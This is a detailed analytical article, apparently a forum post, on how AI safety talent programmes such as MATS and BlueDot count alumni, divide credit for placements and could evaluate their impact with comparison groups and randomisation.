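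Of the 647 people, 139 (21%) had done at least one other fellowship. Since 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, 13 must have done both. The 647 people therefore took at least 647 + 80 + 72 = 799 fellowships, or 1.23 each. If every fellowship counted all its alumni, the combined total would be nearly a quarter too high, and including introductory courses would inflate it further.

The most common direct moves were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. Nine people moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, and nine between GovAI and IAPS. SPAR and AI Safety Camp are not among the nine fellowships, but Clay counted them when they appeared on someone's profile.

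His own table seems to have a small double-counting problem, since the rows for the nine fellowships add up to 665. Nine people moved between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship, so some people who did two of the fellowships probably appear in only one row.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Commenters were less worried. One compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating, and had found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Even a single programme can therefore count some people twice if it adds up its cohorts.

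### The 80% who work in the field

Clay also reports that about 80% of the people in his dataset were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract information about their jobs, then judged himself whether each job counted as AI safety work. He told a commenter that he hadn't used a formal definition and was "eyeballing it a bit". He describes the result as directional.

The dataset may also make the share look too high. It includes current participants, whom Clay may have counted as working in the field because they were on a fellowship. People who have left AI safety have less reason to keep a fellowship on their profile. One commenter noticed that MATS claimed 446 alumni, about twice the 218 Clay found. The commenter suspected that many of the others had left the field, although some senior people might have removed MATS to avoid unwanted messages. If the dataset covers half of all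 alumni, the true share could be from 40% (if none of the missing people work in the field) to 90% (if they all do).

Clay supported his estimate by pointing out that MATS had found a similar proportion among its own alumni. MATS advertises that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. This is weak evidence about the other eight fellowships, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if they all did as well.

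### Earlier steps

The dataset leaves out introductory courses and student groups, so someone who took AI Safety Fundamentals and then went to MATS would appear to have gone straight to MATS. Clay takes the low share of fellows with an earlier fellowship (12%) as a sign that most come from outside the usual sequence of programmes, but many of the other 88% may have taken an introductory course or belonged to a student group. He also warns that people are less likely to list less competitive programmes on LinkedIn, so the 12% is probably too low.

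Later programmes often expect applicants to have some earlier experience. MATS suggests that applicants strengthen their applications by joining programmes such as SPAR, ARENA or ML4Good, a technical boot camp. *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please* (Singh, 2026) gives an example path from a university group through BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior research job. Not everyone takes all these steps, but even two or three make credit hard to divide. For example, one MATS staff member spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, then changed careers in 2025 after taking part in BlueDot's courses and AI Safety Camp, either of which could reasonably count him.

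### Four rules for one job

Suppose a student called Ruth joins her university's introductory fellowship, takes an online course, attends a weekend workshop and then wins a place on a research fellowship. An AI safety organisation hires her when the research fellowship ends. The four rules below divide the credit for her job differently.

| Rule | Campus fellowship | Online course | Workshop | Research fellowship | Total |
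|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| First contact only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last contact only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 1 |

A simple count of alumni gives full credit to each programme a person attended. BlueDot Impact, for example, found 123 alumni in the field and counted them all, whatever else they had done since the course. This is a reasonable way to find out what alumni are doing, but adding up the totals of several programmes can count the same person more than once.

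The next two rules avoid double counting, but they can change which programme looks best. Under the last-contact rule, ERA would lose credit for the 20% of its fellows who did another fellowship later, while MATS would lose credit for 7%. Under the first-contact rule, MATS would lose credit for 15% of its fellows and ERA for 10%. Both would lose much more credit under the first-contact rule if the records also included introductory courses and student groups.

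When credit is split equally, each programme's share depends on how many programmes someone attends. If Ruth also went to a one-day hackathon, every other programme's share would fall from 25% to 20%, even if the hackathon made no difference to her. A provider could also increase its share by splitting a course in two. BlueDot now runs its technical course and its project sprint separately, and if Ruth took both, BlueDot would get 40% of the credit (two shares out of five) instead of 25%. BlueDot could have good reasons for separating them, but equal shares would reward it for doing so even if the teaching stayed the same.

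Giving programmes unequal shares of the credit requires a judgement about which step mattered more, like the one BlueDot made when it divided credit for applicants between adverts and friends.

### Would she have got the job anyway?

None of these rules takes account of what would have happened without a particular programme. To find that out for Ruth, we would have to remove one programme, leave the other three in place and see whether she still got a job in the field. Let 𝐽 be 1 if she gets one and 0 if she doesn't. The effect of programme 𝑖 is then

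𝑑ᵢ = 𝐽(all four programmes) − 𝐽(all except 𝑖).

The answers depend on how the programmes work together. In each row of this table, Ruth gets the job if she attends all four and doesn't get it if she attends none.

| What Ruth needs | Campus fellowship | Online course | Workshop | Research fellowship | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four programmes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Any three of the four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
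| The research fellowship and any one other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the campus fellowship might have interested her in the subject, the online course might have prepared her for the workshop, and a mentor she met there might have chosen her for the research fellowship. If missing any one of these steps would have led her to another career, each of the four programmes has an effect of one job, and adding up their effects gives four jobs when there is only one.

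In the second row, Ruth could have managed without any one of the four programmes. If her university had had no group, for instance, she would have found the online course through an advert. Each programme's individual effect is therefore zero, but removing all four would have changed the outcome. A funder would lose Ruth by closing all four because a careful evaluation of each had found no effect.

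Although the effects in the third row add up to one, as a proper division of the credit would, the funder still couldn't safely close all three of the earlier programmes, since Ruth needed at least one of them. Evaluating programmes one at a time can show what would happen if a single programme closed, but not if several closed together.

Most programmes change people's chances of finding a job rather than making it certain or impossible, but the same problem remains. In an invented example, 40 of 100 students like Ruth find jobs after attending all four programmes. Without the campus fellowship, 15 would find jobs; without the online course, 30; without the workshop, 30; and without the research fellowship, 5. The separate effects are 25, 10, 10 and 35 jobs, which add up to 80, twice the number of people hired. Better measurement would not remove the problem, because four perfect randomised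 trials could produce these results.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that always add up to the combined effect. Each programme's share is the average difference it makes when added, taken across every order in which the programmes could be added. In the third row of the table, adding the research fellowship produces the job unless the fellowship comes first, which happens in a quarter of the orders. The fellowship therefore gets three-quarters of the credit, and the other programmes get one-twelfth each.

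In both of the other rows, however, the Shapley value gives every programme a quarter of the credit. Closing one programme would leave Ruth without her job in the first row and make no difference in the second, so a funder could not use these shares to decide whether to keep it open. The calculation also requires Ruth's chances under all 16 combinations of the four programmes, and nobody has measured anything like that.

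### Adding up programme totals

Adding up the totals that programmes publish does not give the growth of the field. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles, Clay's estimate implies about 520 people from his nine fellowships, and Kairos found about 80. The sum is about 1,600, although 80,000 Hours put the whole field at just over a thousand people in 2025. Differences in dates and definitions explain part of the excess, but some people are almost certainly counted in two or all three totals.

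A list with the duplicates removed would count the alumni who work in the field, but it would not measure the field's growth. It would include people who would have entered anyway and leave out those who entered without a programme. Programmes also rarely subtract people who leave the field.

Costs, by contrast, are undercounted, because each programme counts only its own spending. BlueDot spent about £440 per student on its 2022 course. MATS offered each fellow in its summer 2026 round a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing and office space. If someone needed both programmes to get a job, the cost of filling that job includes both, and BlueDot's cost per alumnus in the field covers only a small part of it. Introductory courses can look to a funder like an extremely cheap way to fill jobs, partly because other programmes pay for the rest of the training.

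### Why early exposure gets too little credit

People looking back on their careers are especially likely to give early programmes too little credit. When someone takes a job, they may have finished a research fellowship a month earlier and their first reading group three years earlier. That may be why Ryan Kidd didn't name his introductory course among the things that had mattered most, although he may have thought it unimportant.

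People remember some early influences, as the many mentions of university groups in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey show. But even when someone remembers their first contact, programmes may have no record of it, because a friend who gives them a book doesn't keep a list of people who might later take a job.

Later programmes also tend to keep better records. BlueDot doesn't know who attended its 2022 course, and a student group may lose its sign-up sheets when its organisers graduate. A research fellowship has fewer participants, pays them and has staff who can stay in touch. MATS received 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that these are subjective views and that successful alumni were more likely to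 answer. The answers also can't show how MATS compares with earlier steps, since the question covered only MATS.

Even a programme that asks about earlier courses may fail to record them properly. The application form for MATS's summer 2026 round mistakenly swapped two sets of questions, so applicants who said they had taken a structured course were asked for details of a research programme, and vice versa. The details are therefore reliable only for people who selected both.

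Programmes could reduce the problem by asking every applicant how and when they first came across AI safety, and recording the answers. An applicant to an introductory course can probably remember a conversation from last month, but may have forgotten it by the time they apply for a research fellowship.

### Do earlier courses predict later selection?

If early courses prepare people well, we might expect their alumni to do better when they apply to more selective programmes. MATS has published data that can be used to partly test this. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 reached the final stage. At that stage, mentors reviewed the applicants to their own research streams and ranked those they might want. Of the 804, 189 were ranked by at least one stream, and MATS offered places to 126.

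MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares the 189 ranked applicants with everyone else using AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher on a given measure than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

| Measure | All applicants | Final stage, empirical track |
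|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds of earlier involvement in AI safety | 0.525 | 0.518 |
| Length of involvement | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |

The number of kinds of involvement hardly predicted selection. This measure is crude because MATS counted how many categories applicants ticked, such as "structured course", so someone who had taken five courses could score the same as someone who had taken one. Because of this and the fault in the form, MATS can't use these answers to tell whether alumni of a particular course did better than others.

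MATS also calls length of involvement a weak predictor, but it was not much weaker than the ranking of risks, which MATS recommends keeping. Streams ranked 15% of the applicants in the top fifth for agreement about risks and 4% of those in the bottom fifth. The results for the two measures are not fully comparable, because only 1,235 people gave a usable answer about length.

Having applied to MATS before was a better predictor. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages, but its figures for the empirical track, the largest, suggest otherwise. About 49% of all returning applicants reached the final stage of that track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Streams then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants who reached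 it and 14.6% of the first-timers who did, a ratio of 1.8, so the final stage contributed at least as much to the gap as the earlier ones.

When a programme accepts someone it once rejected, it is hard to tell how much credit belongs to what they did in between. If MATS rejects someone who then joins SPAR and gets into MATS a year later, SPAR may be the reason. But they may also have improved at work or learned to write a better application. The people who reapply may also have been the strongest of those MATS rejected. MATS acknowledges these possibilities but has no data to separate them, because it asked applicants only whether they had applied before.

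CEA did a similar analysis of 492 applicants for eight of its own jobs in 2021 and 2022. It asked which of 11 activities they had done, such as reading a well-known book on effective altruism, leading a group or attending an EA Global conference. It reported the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no relationship.

Each extra activity went with 1.17 times the odds of passing the trial task. People who had attended a conference or retreat had 2.26 times the odds, which would turn a 10% chance into about 20%. They were also more likely to pass the first sift of applications, as were people who had read one of three books (an odds ratio of 2.80). One-to-one careers coaching from 80,000 Hours did not significantly predict success, although 80,000 Hours was fairly selective about whom it coached. (CEA's table says that 44% of applicants passed the sift, but 360 out of 492 is 73%. The lower figure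 can't be right, because 263 people went on to attempt the trial task.)

One exception was that applicants who said they had chosen a job or degree on effective altruist principles had 0.39 times the odds of passing the trial task. Ben West, who wrote the commentary, thought that highly involved people set themselves a higher standard before saying this. CEA concluded that hiring managers should not filter strongly on self-reported involvement.

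### Why prediction is not effect

Attending a conference may predict success at CEA without improving anyone's work, since keen people are more likely both to attend conferences and to prepare well for job applications. Selectors may also favour signs of involvement for their own sake. West expected hiring managers to be biased towards people who had received coaching, but the results showed no such advantage. At MATS, references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than other references did. An earlier programme might therefore help someone get into MATS by providing a respected referee, even if it taught them little.

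Being selected is also different from doing well afterwards. Across three cohorts, MATS found that a coding test predicted admission (AUC 0.70 to 0.78) but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Restricted range may partly explain this, as at Yale, since mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted.

An introductory course can help its students get into a research fellowship even if having taken it does not predict selection. Suppose that a course doubles its students' chances from 4% to 8%, and that applicants who skipped it, many of whom have doctorates, also have an 8% chance. Both groups would be selected at the same rate, although half of the successful students would owe their places to the course. MATS's data also include only people who applied, so the comparison misses a course's effect on whether people apply, which may be its largest effect.

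### A shared record

Programmes could remove much of the double counting if they knew which alumni they had in common. At present they mostly share information by hand. Singh, who directs a fieldbuilding organisation, describes asking another organisation for its list of applicants who have agreed to be contacted, then searching the list and copying out the relevant people. Those people then have to answer many of the questions again.

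Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons to make this easier. It will hold information about programme participants and job applicants, mainly to help organisations recruit. In September 2026, Kairos was piloting it with several American fieldbuilding organisations and planned to expand it soon. Kairos describes the database as "consent-first" and says candidates will always be able to see everything on their profile, add to it or opt out. It also hopes to use the database to track programmes' impact, but has not yet explained how.

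A shared record would at least allow an accurate count of people. Suppose that three programmes report 60, 50 and 40 placements, with overlaps of 20, 15 and 10 between the pairs, and that 5 people took part in all three. The number of different people is

60 + 50 + 40 − (20 + 15 + 10) + 5 = 110,

not 150. The record could also show the order in which people attended programmes. And because it covers applicants as well as participants, programmes could more easily follow the people they rejected. Candidates could add the book or conversation that first interested them, if Kairos gives them somewhere to put it.

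Asking for consent makes the record less complete and probably makes the programmes look more successful than they are. People who have left the field gain little from a recruitment database, so they have more reason to opt out. If 40 of a course's 100 alumni work in the field and 30 of the other 60 opt out, the share in the database rises from 40% to 57%. Each programme could avoid this by keeping an anonymous count of everyone it accepted, using that as the denominator, and counting those who opted out as unknown.

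Also, people who agree to be found by recruiters haven't necessarily agreed to take part in research on their careers. Clay is cautious with this kind of information and decides person by person who may see his dataset, although he drew it from LinkedIn. Kairos would have a conflict of interest if it used Talent Commons to compare programmes, because it runs several of them. An outside evaluator could do the analysis using codes instead of names, as long as each person kept the same code across programmes.

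## BlueDot's 25% placement claim and the 2026 audit of 17 programmes

In November 2026, BlueDot Impact stated on its home page that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course. The page has no definition of an impactful role and no account of the method, and BlueDot does not appear to have published either elsewhere. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know:

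- who counts as a graduate, since the page mentions "10,000+ alumni" without saying whether they all finished, and BlueDot also offers newcomers a free 90-minute course
- what counts as an impactful role, which could include biosecurity jobs, internships or a few months on one of BlueDot's own career transition grants
- which rounds the figure covers
- how many people replied, if it comes from a survey
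- how many graduates already had such a role when they applied

The last item could change the meaning of the claim. Some participants in BlueDot's 2024 alignment course already did similar work in their jobs. Suppose 15 of every 100 graduates start with an impactful role and keep it. If BlueDot counts everyone who has such a role after six months, only 10 of the 25 graduates it counts have new roles. "Land" suggests that BlueDot counts only new roles, but the word could also cover moves from one AI safety job to another.

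Programmes in other fields publish participants' employment status at entry. Generation, a charity that trains people for jobs, reports that 90% of its learners are unemployed when they join and 83% are in work within six months. If both figures describe the same people, at least 73 of every 100 went from unemployment to a job. This rules out the possibility that most of those in work already had jobs when they joined, but it doesn't measure the effect of the training, because many unemployed people find work within six months anyway.

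### How many people would 25% be?

A quarter of 10,000 alumni is 2,500 people. On the same page, BlueDot says that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. Those alumni would make up more than 80% of a field of 3,000 people, or half of a field of 5,000. Some may have since left their roles, but a quarter of all alumni are very unlikely to have moved into AI safety jobs. The claim must cover fewer people or a broader set of roles.

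The table shows how much the number depends on who is included. The 75% completion rate and the 20% response rate are invented.

| What "25% of our graduates" could mean | Group | People with roles |
|---|---|---|
| All alumni | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Alumni who finished, if 75% did | 7,500 | 1,875 |
| One year's participants, such as those of 2024 | 3,500 | 875 |
| Alumni who answered a survey, if 20% did | 2,000 | 500 |

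If the 25% comes from a survey, BlueDot can't safely apply it to the people who didn't reply. With a 20% response rate, the 500 people in the last row would be 5% of all alumni if none of the non-respondents had found a role.

BlueDot's earlier figures also fit poorly with a steady rate of 25%. In a 2025 job advert, BlueDot Impact said it had trained about 5,000 people since 2022 and that around 1,000 of them, or 20%, worked in high-impact jobs. 80,000 Hours later reported that BlueDot had reached more than 7,000 people, but the number in full-time AI safety roles was still nearly 1,000. At 25%, the extra 2,000 people should have added about 500. Many of them may not have had six months to find a job, 80,000 Hours may have used a narrower definition, or someone may have updated the number trained but not the number placed. In another job-board description, BlueDot gives 7,000 people trained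 but says only that "hundreds" work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It does not say whether they are among the 1,000.

The claimed speed is also surprising. About 32% of the people who were outside the field when they joined BlueDot's 2022 course had entered it two years later. At an even pace, about 8% would have entered within six months, so the current claim implies a rate three times as high. BlueDot now selects more strictly, funds some career changes and operates in a much larger job market, all of which could help participants enter the field faster. But the 2022 participants were unusually keen, and a looser definition of success would explain the difference just as well.

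The 25% figure is too low if BlueDot's denominator includes people who finished in September 2026. They had not yet had six months by November, so BlueDot should leave them out.

### The audit

In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, who had also criticised Kairos's count, published an audit of 17 talent programmes that used the 25% claim as one of its examples. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find the programmes' published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

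| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Like Kairos's search for alumni, this method is better at removing false positives than at finding what was missed. If the AI overlooked a comparison group described in an old blog post, the audit would count it as absent. Still, the zero in the first row is probably right or very close to it. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit at length, and he defended his programme with survey results rather than a comparison group.

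The audit covers only what programmes publish. A programme may have good internal data, and one with poor data may still work well. Thomas-Walters also acknowledges that most of these organisations are small and busy, with no trained evaluators.

She concludes that rigour seems to fall as funding rises. Her main examples are BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, which operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. He also pointed out that MATS has the most money of the group and shares a lot of data, and the audit calls MATS one of the most transparent. The pattern therefore rests on a few cases, and MATS is a large exception. BlueDot has also published better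 evidence than the claim on its home page, in a 2022 study that gave its denominator and described its method.

Some of the highest placement figures appear in recruitment posts and donation appeals, where readers are least likely to find details. LASR Labs, a research programme, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos reports 70% in an appeal for donations, but it also gives the underlying counts (58 out of 83), which BlueDot does not.

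### What the audit covers about introductory courses

The table's 17 entries come from 14 organisations, because Kairos has four entries, one for itself and one each for SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project. Only BlueDot mainly runs introductory courses, though Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project also work with students. Most of the others train researchers or place people in jobs. The audit didn't examine individual student groups or local courses such as the one in Germany.

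Some of those small groups would have done better than the average entry, because they published enough for readers to see how weak their data was. AIS Collab Germany and the founders of the UBC group published the number of survey replies alongside the number of participants. The effective altruism group at LSE compared the applicants it admitted with those it rejected.

AI Safety Camp, which puts people in mentored project teams for a few weeks, is the closest of the research programmes to an introductory course. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* concluded that the camp's largest contribution was producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. From surveys and later tracking, Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly fit that description, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. This implies a cost per participant of about $1,200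 ($12,000 × 10%) to $1,500 ($30,000 × 5%).

Arb's estimate of 5% to 10% is close to the 6% of people on BlueDot's 2022 course who entered the field without having planned to. Neither estimate had a comparison group, and Arb warned that people who seem transformed by the camp may not have needed it, because it attracts people who are already interested. But both are attempts to estimate a course's effect, and both are far below 25%. BlueDot's advertised figure is not comparable with Arb's because it includes everyone who would have found a role anyway.

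Outside assessments can have conflicts of interest too. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's directors were alumni of the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

### Would someone else have taken the job?

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if two things are true: the person would not otherwise have entered, and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Let 𝑎 be the share of placed people who would not have entered without the programme, and 𝑏 the share of posts that the employer would not have filled as well. If the two are unrelated, the share of placements that count as growth is

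𝑎 × 𝑏.

If 𝑎 is 40% and 𝑏 is 50%, 100 placements add 20 people. This slightly underestimates the gain, because the candidate who narrowly missed the job may take another one in the field. But even perfect information about what participants would have done is not enough to work out how many people the placements add.

Almost nobody has published evidence on 𝑏. The only evidence Thomas-Walters found was 80,000 Hours' count of 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering. This count doesn't show that the next candidate would have been worse. MATS has interviewed staff at funders, think tanks, AI companies and government bodies about the people they need, but it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final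 round and what they would have done without the successful candidate.

An introductory course would find this hard to arrange, since its alumni may take jobs years later at employers that have never heard of it. It could at least report the kinds of jobs they take, which BlueDot's single figure of 25% does not show. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and evidence that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers. If so, a course may add more by attracting one experienced manager than by attracting several aspiring researchers.

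A programme can also help employers by identifying good candidates, even if it doesn't change who enters the field. Thomas-Walters accepted this when a commenter raised it, and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. Generation reports that 64% of its employed graduates hired in the past year went to employers that had hired its graduates before, which is some evidence of this benefit. BlueDot says hiring managers at all the major AI companies recruit from its community, but gives no numbers. The benefit is probably small for a course like the German one, where employers can infer almost nothing about a candidate from their admission.

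### MATS on speed and urgency

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have got there. It chooses the strongest applicants. On this view, the right measure is the time saved, and comparing how many people eventually enter the field would miss most of the benefit.

He cited a MATS alumni survey in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. The response rate was 46%, and about 80 people seem to have answered, since 16 of them made up 20% of respondents.

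The 78% combines two very different answers, "possibly" and "probably". If "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" means a 75% chance, the programme was responsible for between 23% of the publications (if everyone in the 78% answered "possibly") and 59% (if they all answered "probably"). Publishing the two answers separately would take no extra work. A commenter from the global health field also told Kidd that participant surveys are among the weakest forms of evidence, even when well made.

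Thomas-Walters was also struck by MATS's finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, though motivation may not have been enough without a mentor. Her warning applies more strongly to introductory courses, whose participants are all unpaid.

A commenter proposed choosing one round of MATS fellows partly at random. Kidd objected that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so every round counts, and that MATS depends on volunteer mentors who want to choose their own fellows. He added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections to randomising are reasonable for a research fellowship but much weaker for a course like BlueDot's, where no mentor chooses the participants and a borderline applicant takes up one seat in a discussion group. As Thomas-Walters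 replied, urgency is also no reason to avoid looking up past applicants, since that would not change who gets a place.

### If a few people matter most

A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, which runs short training camps, argued that a camp of 15 people is mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The commenter added that comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would reveal nothing about the top three. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to borderline applicants.

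Both could be right, because the answer depends on how the two tendencies balance. Suppose each of the top three would contribute 20 times as much to the field as each of the other 12. If the camp raises the chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points for the top three and 20 points for the others, its expected benefit is

3 × 20 × 0.05 = 3 from the top three, and 12 × 1 × 0.20 = 2.4 from the rest.

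The top three still account for more than half of the benefit, although the camp changes their chances only a quarter as much. If the camp changed their chances by 3 points, they would account for less than half. All these numbers are invented, and no programme has measured the real ones.

Founders are the clearest case for the commenter's view. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A new organisation also creates jobs, so there is little question of who else might have filled the founder's post. But one founder's judgement about his own career doesn't show how often a programme has this effect, and the same programme's results would look very different if it had missed him.

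### Evaluations that funders keep private

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the findings, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. If he is right, the funder may be basing its grants on evidence that isn't public. He thought a funder with deep knowledge of AI safety might judge a programme better than an outside evaluator who lacks it.

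Other commenters disagreed, partly because choosing the best of the available grants, as a funder does, is different from measuring what a programme caused. Private evaluations also can't help an applicant deciding between courses, a smaller donor, or an organiser in another city who wants to know what works. Outsiders can't check them for mistakes either, such as pooling "possibly" with "probably". Kidd himself said he would prefer an independent analysis from a capable team, though he thought such a team would be hard to hire. Coefficient Giving has said its applicants monitor outcomes in widely varying ways and that it may try to set clearer standards. A standard definition of a placement would be a useful start, since BlueDot, Kairos and Georgia Tech seem to use different ones.

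### ML4Good publishes its assessment

ML4Good runs free eight-day residential camps with separate tracks for technical work and for governance and strategy. Soon after the audit, it published an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, and said the audit had nudged it to do so.

According to ML4Good, the assessment gives the survey's response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method, and tries to estimate the outcomes of people who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the camps but before surveying alumni, so it couldn't pick whichever measure looked best once the answers were in. Choosing them before the camps would have given more protection, because by the time of the survey staff would already have known what many alumni were doing.

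The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. It has said it invites about 40 applicants to interview for each camp and chooses about 20, so four camps would provide roughly 80 participants and a comparison group of 80 rejected interviewees. If 30% of the participants and 15% of the rejected interviewees later worked in the field, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, just small enough to distinguish the difference from chance.

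Participants and rejected applicants would need the same follow-up. ML4Good's participants agree to complete later surveys when they apply, but a rejected applicant has little reason to answer one. If ML4Good surveyed both groups and counted only the positive replies, it would find more jobs among participants even if the camp had no effect. Looking everyone up online would be fairer. One commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. For the 108 people BlueDot turned down in 2022, that would cost at most $5,400.

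### Applicants near the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes compare applicants just above the cutoff for admission with those just below it. Their scores are so similar that they should have had about the same prospects, so a sudden difference in later careers at the cutoff probably comes from the programme. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

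𝑌 = 𝛼 + 𝜏𝐷 + 𝛽(𝑠 − 𝑐),

where 𝑌 is the outcome, 𝑠 the applicant's score, 𝑐 the cutoff, and 𝐷 is 1 for people who were admitted and 0 for the rest. The term with 𝛽 allows for the fact that people with higher scores tend to do better anyway, and 𝜏 is the jump at the cutoff. She suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, since anyone can usually find it online.

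The design needs no new applicants and delays nobody. Programmes already have the scores, but Thomas-Walters notes that they collected this data for admissions and would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use it for research. She recommends adding a checkbox to future application forms.

The comparison works best when the order of applicants near the cutoff is close to random. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and again later. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and the two who did best had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average", so small gaps in such ratings mean little. Panels can also add noise. A commenter with technical hiring experience described one whose members had been scoring different qualities under the same label.

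Many introductory courses don't turn away enough people for this to work.

| Course | Applied | Turned away |
|---|---|---|
| German course, winter 2023 | 118 | at most 5 |
| German course, summer 2024 | 83 | 1 |
| UBC, autumn 2024 | 58 | 26 |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 | 108 |
| Georgia Tech, fall 2025 | 244 | about 164 |

The German course rejected only one person in 2024, who can't serve as a comparison group for the 82 it accepted. A course that rejects only a few people is also likely to have a particular reason for each rejection, such as an application with no real answers, so the people it rejects differ from the weakest people it admits.

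Even at Georgia Tech, only applicants near the cutoff are useful for the comparison. If there were 40 people on each side, with placement rates of 20% and 10%, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Thomas-Walters recognises that most programmes are too small and suggests pooling their data, but this would produce one average for programmes that may differ greatly.

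Some courses have no single cutoff either. Organisers often choose people partly for other reasons, as Yale's did when each interviewer picked favourites, or fill discussion groups based on who is free on which evening. People rejected from an introductory course can also read most of the same material and join a different course next month, whereas people rejected from a research fellowship lose a mentor and a stipend. The comparison would therefore measure the value of a place on that particular course, which may be small even if learning about AI safety in a group has a large effect.

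BlueDot is the main exception, because it now rejects more than half of the thousands of applicants to its overview course. If it keeps numerical scores, it could look for a jump in outcomes at the cutoff. If it has only a few broad grades, like the "strong yes" it used in 2024, applicants within each grade would vary too much to treat those on either side of the cutoff as equals.

### Random delays and invitations

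A course can also create a fair comparison without rejecting anyone, by randomly choosing who starts now and who starts in six months. After six months, organisers compare how many people in each group have found a role, and then the second group takes the course. This would suit BlueDot well because it runs the same courses repeatedly and its placement claim already covers the first six months.

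If 25% of the people offered an immediate place had a new role by then, compared with 15% of those waiting, BlueDot would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 25% and 20%, it would need about 1,100 in each group. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024, so both sizes are feasible. It would have to count everyone it offered a place, including those who never turned up, because the waiting group also includes people who wouldn't have turned up.

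Some people would take another course while they waited, which would make BlueDot's look less effective, and others might put off their job search until they had taken BlueDot's, which would make it look more effective. The comparison also ends after six months, so it can't show whether the course brings more people into the field or only brings them in sooner. Commenters on the audit worried that it would be unfair to turn down the best applicant by lottery, but a delay is easier to defend than a rejection because everyone gets a place.

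BlueDot could test its formats in a similar way. It offers the same courses over one intensive week or several part-time weeks, and some applicants could probably manage either. Assigning those applicants to a format at random would show which one leads to more finished courses and jobs, but not whether either is better than no course.

A student group that accepts everyone and teaches once a term may not be able to delay people, but it can choose whom to invite. Suppose a group has a mailing list of 400 students and sends a personal invitation to a random 200. If 30% of those invited take the course, compared with 10% of the others, and 6% later work in the field, compared with 4%, the estimated effect on the people who came because of the invitation is

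(6% − 4%) ÷ (30% − 10%) = 10 percentage points.

This assumes that the invitation affected careers only through the course. The estimate would also be far too uncertain to use, because detecting a difference between 6% and 4% takes more than 1,800 people in each half. A single group could use the method for a more common outcome, such as coming to an event the next term. Finding an effect on careers would take dozens of groups that sent their invitations in the same way and followed up with everyone on their lists.
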